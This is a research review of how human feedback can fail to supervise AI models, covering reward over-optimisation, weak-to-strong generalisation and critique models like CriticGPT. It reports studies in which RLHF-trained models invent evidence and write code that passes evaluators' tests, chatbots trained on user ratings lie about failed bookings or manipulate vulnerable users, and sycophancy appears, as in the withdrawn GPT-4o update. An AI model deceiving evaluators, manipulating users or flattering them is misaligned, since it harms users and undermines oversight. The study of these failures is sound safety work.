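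Better reward models and fresh comparisons bring the score closer to evaluators' approval, but they don't correct evaluators' mistakes. If approval is 82% for system A and 92% for system B, these methods move the policy closer to B, even if A is better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out people who choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and they cite the example of a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball.

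Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

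Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the improvement over the original policy can be at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, σ is the spread in quality between answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm.

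The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the evaluator, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score that each reward model could reach rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity grows very slowly. If the pattern continues, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require a total of about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, and would require 150 million. The researchers have not yet confirmed the pattern with human preferences or by training a policy, as they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

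### Students that outperform their supervisors

A model trained on flawed labels doesn't necessarily learn the flaws. A large language model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked. Labels might then only need to indicate which task people have in mind, so a moderate number of wrong labels might not matter much.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the larger model could do with perfect supervision, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels, and called its performance the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered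 (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the median was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none of it when the supervisor was tiny. Passing the labels through a chain of progressively larger models improved the chess results.

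The results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. Leike, who worked on the experiments, took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to systems smarter than their evaluators. He added that the argument is an analogy rather than a proof, because people differ from small models.

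Burns and colleagues also did not carry out the last step of RLHF, training a policy against the student. They measured how accurately the student judged ordinary answers. A reward model that has recovered 80% of the gap still makes some of its supervisor's mistakes, and strong optimisation could favour the answers it misjudges.

### When to expect copying

In further experiments, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping their accuracy the same. They began with a supervisor that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes. Students trained on this supervisor's labels barely improved on it. The researchers then made equally accurate labels by reversing correct ones at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels, because the mistakes followed no pattern that the students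 could learn.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion of the answer and asked for the student's own. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra training for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

Human mistakes may be easy to copy in this way, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and get very good at predicting what people will think and say. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. But the supervisors were small models, and the students had not been trained to predict small models' opinions. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic. A future system might learn to predict the evaluator's verdict, like the human simulator that Christiano,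 Cotra and Xu described.

Longer training can also lead the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. But finding that moment required the correct labels, and developers who had those would not need a weak supervisor.

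Theoretical work supports the idea that students must disagree with their supervisors to do better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound from earlier research:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Here the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes only in ideal conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the misfit is zero, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The proofs often assume that the student can represent the right answer. If it can't, disagreeing with the supervisor would not be enough to make it more accurate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate, with confidence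 that matches its accuracy.

Less accurate evaluators can therefore train a better system. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a system inherits the evaluators' errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one group of evaluators is right 85% of the time and misjudges every bad answer that is long, while another is right 75% of the time and makes random mistakes. With enough labels, a system trained by the second group could average out the mistakes and come close to full accuracy, while one trained by the first could learn the error about long answers and stay near 85%. Developers who chose evaluators by accuracy alone would pick the first group.

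Recent methods try to identify which labels are reliable. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student model on the examples where it is most confident. This presumably works only if the student has not already learned the bias, since a student that has learned it could be confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a system to judge when the supervisor is reliable. The paper also notes that students of weak supervisors have generally performed worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when new examples differ from the training data.

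### Closing the gap with AI researchers

In 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result on the kind of task where OpenAI's students had done worst, predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

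One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels accordingly. Suppose the supervisor says that answer A is better and is right about such cases 70% of the time, whereas the student initially gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

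The corrected label therefore leans towards B. The student trains on labels like this one, and the method then uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors.

It is unclear how far these methods will transfer. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor there. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

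The agents also had help that developers would lack in practice. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from those labels. Nobody could provide such scores for a task that nobody can judge reliably. The scores guided the agents towards methods that worked, but also rewarded shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for example, the agents discovered that the most common answer was often the right one, so they could score well without using the supervisor at all.

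### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can avoid unreliable labels by training only on problems that people can judge well, but they must then hope that the model applies what it has learned to harder problems.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this with competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 to check each step, the final answer or both. When the reward models helped choose between solutions to problems from all five levels, results improved on levels 4 and 5 too. A 34-billion-parameter language model, also trained only on easy problems, got 52.5% of the test problems right when a reward model ranked 1,024 attempts at each. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts gave at most 46.0%. Some of the difference may come from the larger number of attempts.

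*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the performance gap between an untrained model and one trained on hard examples. Easy examples could work better than hard ones if the hard ones were labelled less accurately or cost more to label. But the benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training examples, and the models might have seen some of the hard test questions before.

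The chess experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest a limit to how far training on easy problems helps with harder ones. Models trained on puzzles with Elo ratings below about 1,200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

All these researchers could check whether the training had carried over to the hard problems, because they had the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers won't have such answers for the tasks where checking matters most. They imagine training an AI agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements, and if people can't judge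 the new experiment, they won't find out. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must either understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or improve people's ability to judge the hard task.

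## Does training for human approval teach models to mislead?

The experiments on over-optimisation and on weak supervisors used AI models in place of human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at getting its wrong answers accepted. They call the second outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. The term implies nothing about what the model intends. Other researchers later found faults in the training that change what the results mean.

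### Testing real evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's automatic tests for that problem, 34 on average.

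Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained them on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- Also for reading, a general reward model predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.
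- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. For each task, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which answers were which. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and the researchers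 had already dropped applicants who did badly or were careless in a trial round.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. It did change the evaluators' verdicts:

| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
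| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. With the general reward, about half of the answers were wrong, so a 23.5-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself add roughly 12 points to approval, enough to account for the whole increase.

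The evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they spent at least as much time checking. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

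For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

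Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to recognise. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, its arguments defended one answer throughout, and their logical errors were harder to spot. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. In an argument about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up.

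Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator correctly rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

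Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe would pick out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little or no better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned a distinct mode for writing bad code, while the RLHF model had learned to write code that passes easy tests, and may not internally represent its wrong code as wrong. Whatever the reason, a detector's success on deception that was deliberately trained in is poor evidence that it will catch errors that arise in ordinary training.

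### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this experiment. They reproduced its training result for the general reward, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

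Chandna and colleagues found that the policy had seen only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. GPT-4o can be wrong about this, though it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

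A policy that answered the remaining 12% or so of questions perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. The actual policy was right about 52% of the time before RLHF, so it had almost no room to improve.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one and could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. The main text of the original paper does not discuss this. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but a reader could hardly have spotted the problem from that list, because it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, and the policy did see part of it.

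Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, so they needed a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that can read longer texts. They also made the policy reason before choosing an answer and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

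To find out how much of this came from the stories, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the stories made most of the difference to what the policy learned. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which is how they define reward hacking in this case. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this run counts against that. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped to stop it, and they did not test these separately. A milder version of the original pattern remained, since the reward still rose while accuracy hardly moved.

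### What Wen and colleagues replied

One version of Chandna and colleagues' analysis includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to imitate evaluators who have too little time to check a long article, and earlier experiments on the same reading questions had also used judges who couldn't read the full text. They still consider the behaviour unintended because they had not told the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or deliberately rewarded it. On the shortened stories, they said that common training software cuts long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

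Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations came from the story. They would consider both problems serious bugs in a company's training system.

The reply is more convincing about the reward models than about the policy. Evaluators often do judge a summary or an argument without reading the source, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have the same limitation. But an AI system that summarises a document has normally read it. A realistic experiment would give the full text to the policy but not to the reward model, and neither team ran one. Such an experiment would help show whether training still favours persuasive errors when the policy has the information it needs to answer honestly.

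### How much of the finding survives

The re-examination didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. Each run with full stories needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the team had a small academic budget. The task-specific reward model had the same blind spot, so there is little reason to expect the results from that setting to be more reliable.

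People undoubtedly accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. On the reading task, though, they did so in an unusual situation, where the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. When the right answer was available, giving it was a good way to earn the reward, even from a reward model trained on ordinary chat preferences. The increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate are therefore a poor estimate of the increase to expect from a competently run system.

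The programming result is more credible. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, because the policy usually received the whole problem and still learned to write wrong programs that passed evaluators' tests. The main limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests chosen to imitate hurried evaluators, not from human judgements. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward misses the same errors as the evaluators, but not how often real annotation produces such a reward.

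Chandna and colleagues accept the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They consider it clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in real products. Those products, however, learned from their users' ratings, which differ from those of paid evaluators.

### Learning from users' ratings

Paid evaluators usually follow instructions and judge answers to questions that matter little to them. A developer can train these evaluators, check their work and stop using the careless ones. Users rate answers to their own questions, without instructions, and may be upset, hopeful or looking for permission to do something. Their ratings are tempting to train models on because they are free and plentiful.

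Carroll, one of the authors of the re-examination, had studied this earlier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. AI models played the users. The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful wishes, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
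- In booking chats, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.
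- In political chats, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion.

The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start in almost all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking case is a simple example of partial observability.

In the therapy chats, the researchers also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. They divided users into a vulnerable group, whose background information suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and to give harmful encouragement only to them.

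Some invented numbers show why so small a group can matter. Suppose that vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of them 10% and 70% of the time:

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
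| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

A chatbot that can tell vulnerable users from other users gains a little approval by treating them differently, and the other users' ratings don't discourage this. Those ratings would protect vulnerable users if the chatbot had to treat everyone alike. A developer would see approval rise by one point. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

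Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reliably reveal the problem either, and the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training hardly reduced the manipulation but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the judge presumably missed.

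Williams and colleagues also let the models reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded, so a reader might find a sincere-sounding argument for bad advice.

These results all depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to be exploitable. The researchers claim only that a small minority of real people might rate conversations this way. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist. How many real users would reward harmful advice is still unknown.

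Training can also produce language that is misleading but not an outright lie. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) each rose by about 4%. All four also became markedly more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

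### Why OpenAI's checks missed the problem

The best-documented case in a real product is the sycophantic GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train it. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version before release also seemed to like it.

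That trial could not have been much of a safeguard. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. A model that had learned to please users would do well on all three. The trial confirmed that training had raised approval, but because it used nearly the same measure as the training, it couldn't show where users' approval differed from the answers' real value.

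OpenAI overrode the expert testers' doubts because the trial results were good. The testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone.

Two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and later withdrew the update. OpenAI said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the quantitative results look good.

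One of the other changes in the update involved the model's memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI reports that such memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. The company did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

### When agreement pays

Sycophancy was a known problem well before the GPT‑4o update, and it can arise without training on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined preference data that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises their findings: people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for a model of these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. It also cites later studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to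 100% of the time, or supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with it or corrects it. In their model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to the power β × r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. If every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correction, and a share p of answers agreed before training, the share that agree afterwards is

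p × exp(βg) / (p × exp(βg) + 1 − p)

Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. If β is 1 and answers that agree with the user score one point higher, the share rises to 40%. If they score one point lower, it falls to 8%. If the model is surer of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time before training, the one-point advantage raises the share to only 2.7%.

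Real answers of each type vary in score, and the effect of strong optimisation depends more on the highest scores than on the average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. Training with β at 0.5 reduces agreement, but stronger optimisation, with β at 1, increases it, because the charming answers gain more probability than the other agreeing answers lose. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training could therefore wrongly expect more training to reduce it further.

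Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken opinion or doubt, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they picked the best-scoring answer from a growing number of attempts, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others.

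So the reward models favoured correcting the user more often than not, and optimisation made the answers more truthful on most prompts. That fits the rerun of the reading experiment, where training on general preferences raised accuracy once the stories were available. But favouring the user's mistake on a third of prompts is still a serious fault, which an average over all prompts could hide.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might prefer answers that agree with the user. Such an answer can seem kinder, even to an evaluator who knows it is wrong, or the evaluator may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the evaluator is then the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect training on users' ratings to produce more sycophancy than training on independent evaluators' ratings. Nobody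 has yet tested this directly, though it would help explain why the clearest real-world failure involved users' ratings.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to keep training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In the example about Sydney, every agreeing answer scores one point too high, so the correction would subtract one point. The original 20% would remain, because the correction only prevents an increase. The researchers proved that this is the smallest change to the training result that prevents the increase, but they did not train a model with it.

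To apply the penalty, developers need software that detects when an answer agrees with a false belief. This is easy when the user states the belief outright, but harder when the answer endorses it by omission. Strong optimisation would also favour any form of agreement that the detector misses. Someone also has to know that the belief is false, so the problem of evaluators knowing less than the system remains.

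The difficulty may grow when people supervise a model over many turns. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many safety measures rely on people correcting a system as it works. If the system tends to agree with whatever its supervisor last said, each correction may push it further towards the supervisor's opinion, even when that opinion is wrong.

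## AI help in judging: critiques, smaller questions and debate

Evaluators who overlook an error can often recognise it once somebody points it out. For example, a reviewer may miss a faulty line of code but see the problem in seconds if a note marks the line and describes an input that breaks it. AI systems could write such notes, split a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge, or argue against each other in front of the evaluator. A person still makes the final judgement, but has to assess the AI's help as well as the work itself.

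### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The models learned to criticise by imitating critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting was a video game.

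The researchers then asked paid evaluators to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a subtle flaw. The person who planted a flaw could check whether the evaluators had found it, which gave the researchers something close to an answer key.

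| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries in which evaluators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |

Evaluators who saw the critiques rated the model's own summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who worked alone. Both groups took about the same time. A reward model trained on the assisted ratings would therefore have learned from people who had noticed more of the flaws. However, many of the extra flaws they noticed were minor, and the assisted evaluators still missed more than half of the planted ones.

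It is also unclear how far these results apply to work that people can't judge alone. Evaluators needed at most about ten minutes for a summary, so a careful person could have found the flaws unaided. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that on a harder task, an evaluator might be unable to tell a sound critique of a bad answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

### Flaws a model recognises but does not explain

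A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model writes answers, tells good answers from poor ones, and explains what is wrong with the poor ones.

To compare these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question, used different methods to choose between them, and measured how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model. If the ordinary answer is one of the original two, a perfect method picks that same answer half the time, which is a tie and counts as half a win, and picks a better one the other half. A perfect method therefore scores 75%, and choosing at random scores 50%.

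One method used the model's verdict on whether each answer had flaws. The other used its critiques, with a person deciding whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Suppose the model's verdicts score 64% and its critiques 58%. The six-point gap then measures what the model can detect but doesn't explain successfully to a person.

The researchers found a gap of this kind on summaries, and it didn't shrink as the models got larger. They also found one on a logic puzzle, but on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better than the verdicts. A gap can have a harmless cause. For instance, the model might recognise a careless author's writing style and predict that the summary is poor without having detected anything wrong with it. But it might also have detected a specific flaw that it doesn't reveal to the evaluator, which is a small-scale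 version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues don't know whether this would continue if developers used reinforcement learning to train both the answers and the critiques. Their models were trained only to imitate people, which did little to encourage flaws that no person would have thought of, or answers designed to survive criticism.

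### CriticGPT

Reviewing code takes more specialised knowledge than reviewing a short summary. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts of the answer it criticises, and comments on each.

McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with RLHF, so people had to judge the critiques. That brings back the original problem, because a contractor who missed a bug may also misjudge a comment about it. The researchers got around this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing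 at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

Contractors agreed with each other less when they ranked critiques of unaltered code than when they ranked critiques of code with inserted bugs. Critics trained only on the rankings for unaltered code also did much worse in automated tests.

For comparison, contractors from ChatGPT's training programme wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, the figure was 63%, but a person had already caught all of those errors, so they were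 probably easier than average for people to find.

McAleese and colleagues think contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The next biggest reason, in their view, was lack of knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some bugs.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a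 problem. About three-quarters of these reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program, added a bonus to the reward model's score for each passage a critique quoted, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

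In an invented example, a critic reviews 100 programs with one real bug each. Evaluators need five minutes to investigate an invented bug, and believe one in five of them:

| | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs caught | 50 | 75 |
| Invented bugs | 30 | 150 |
| Time spent on invented bugs | 2.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Invented bugs that evaluators believe | 6 | 30 |

The long critiques catch 25 more bugs, but they take ten more hours and lead evaluators to mark down sound code 24 more times. Whether they are worth using depends on what the ratings are for. Before a release, missing a security hole may be much worse than spending hours on false alarms. In training, when evaluators believe false alarms, the policy learns to avoid sound code. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for RLHF, because finding out would take a separate, expensive training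 run for each setting.

Having contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques improved the balance between finding serious problems and inventing bugs. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques contractors wrote unaided, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They did not cover more of the serious problems than CriticGPT's did, so the contractors helped mostly by removing bad comments.

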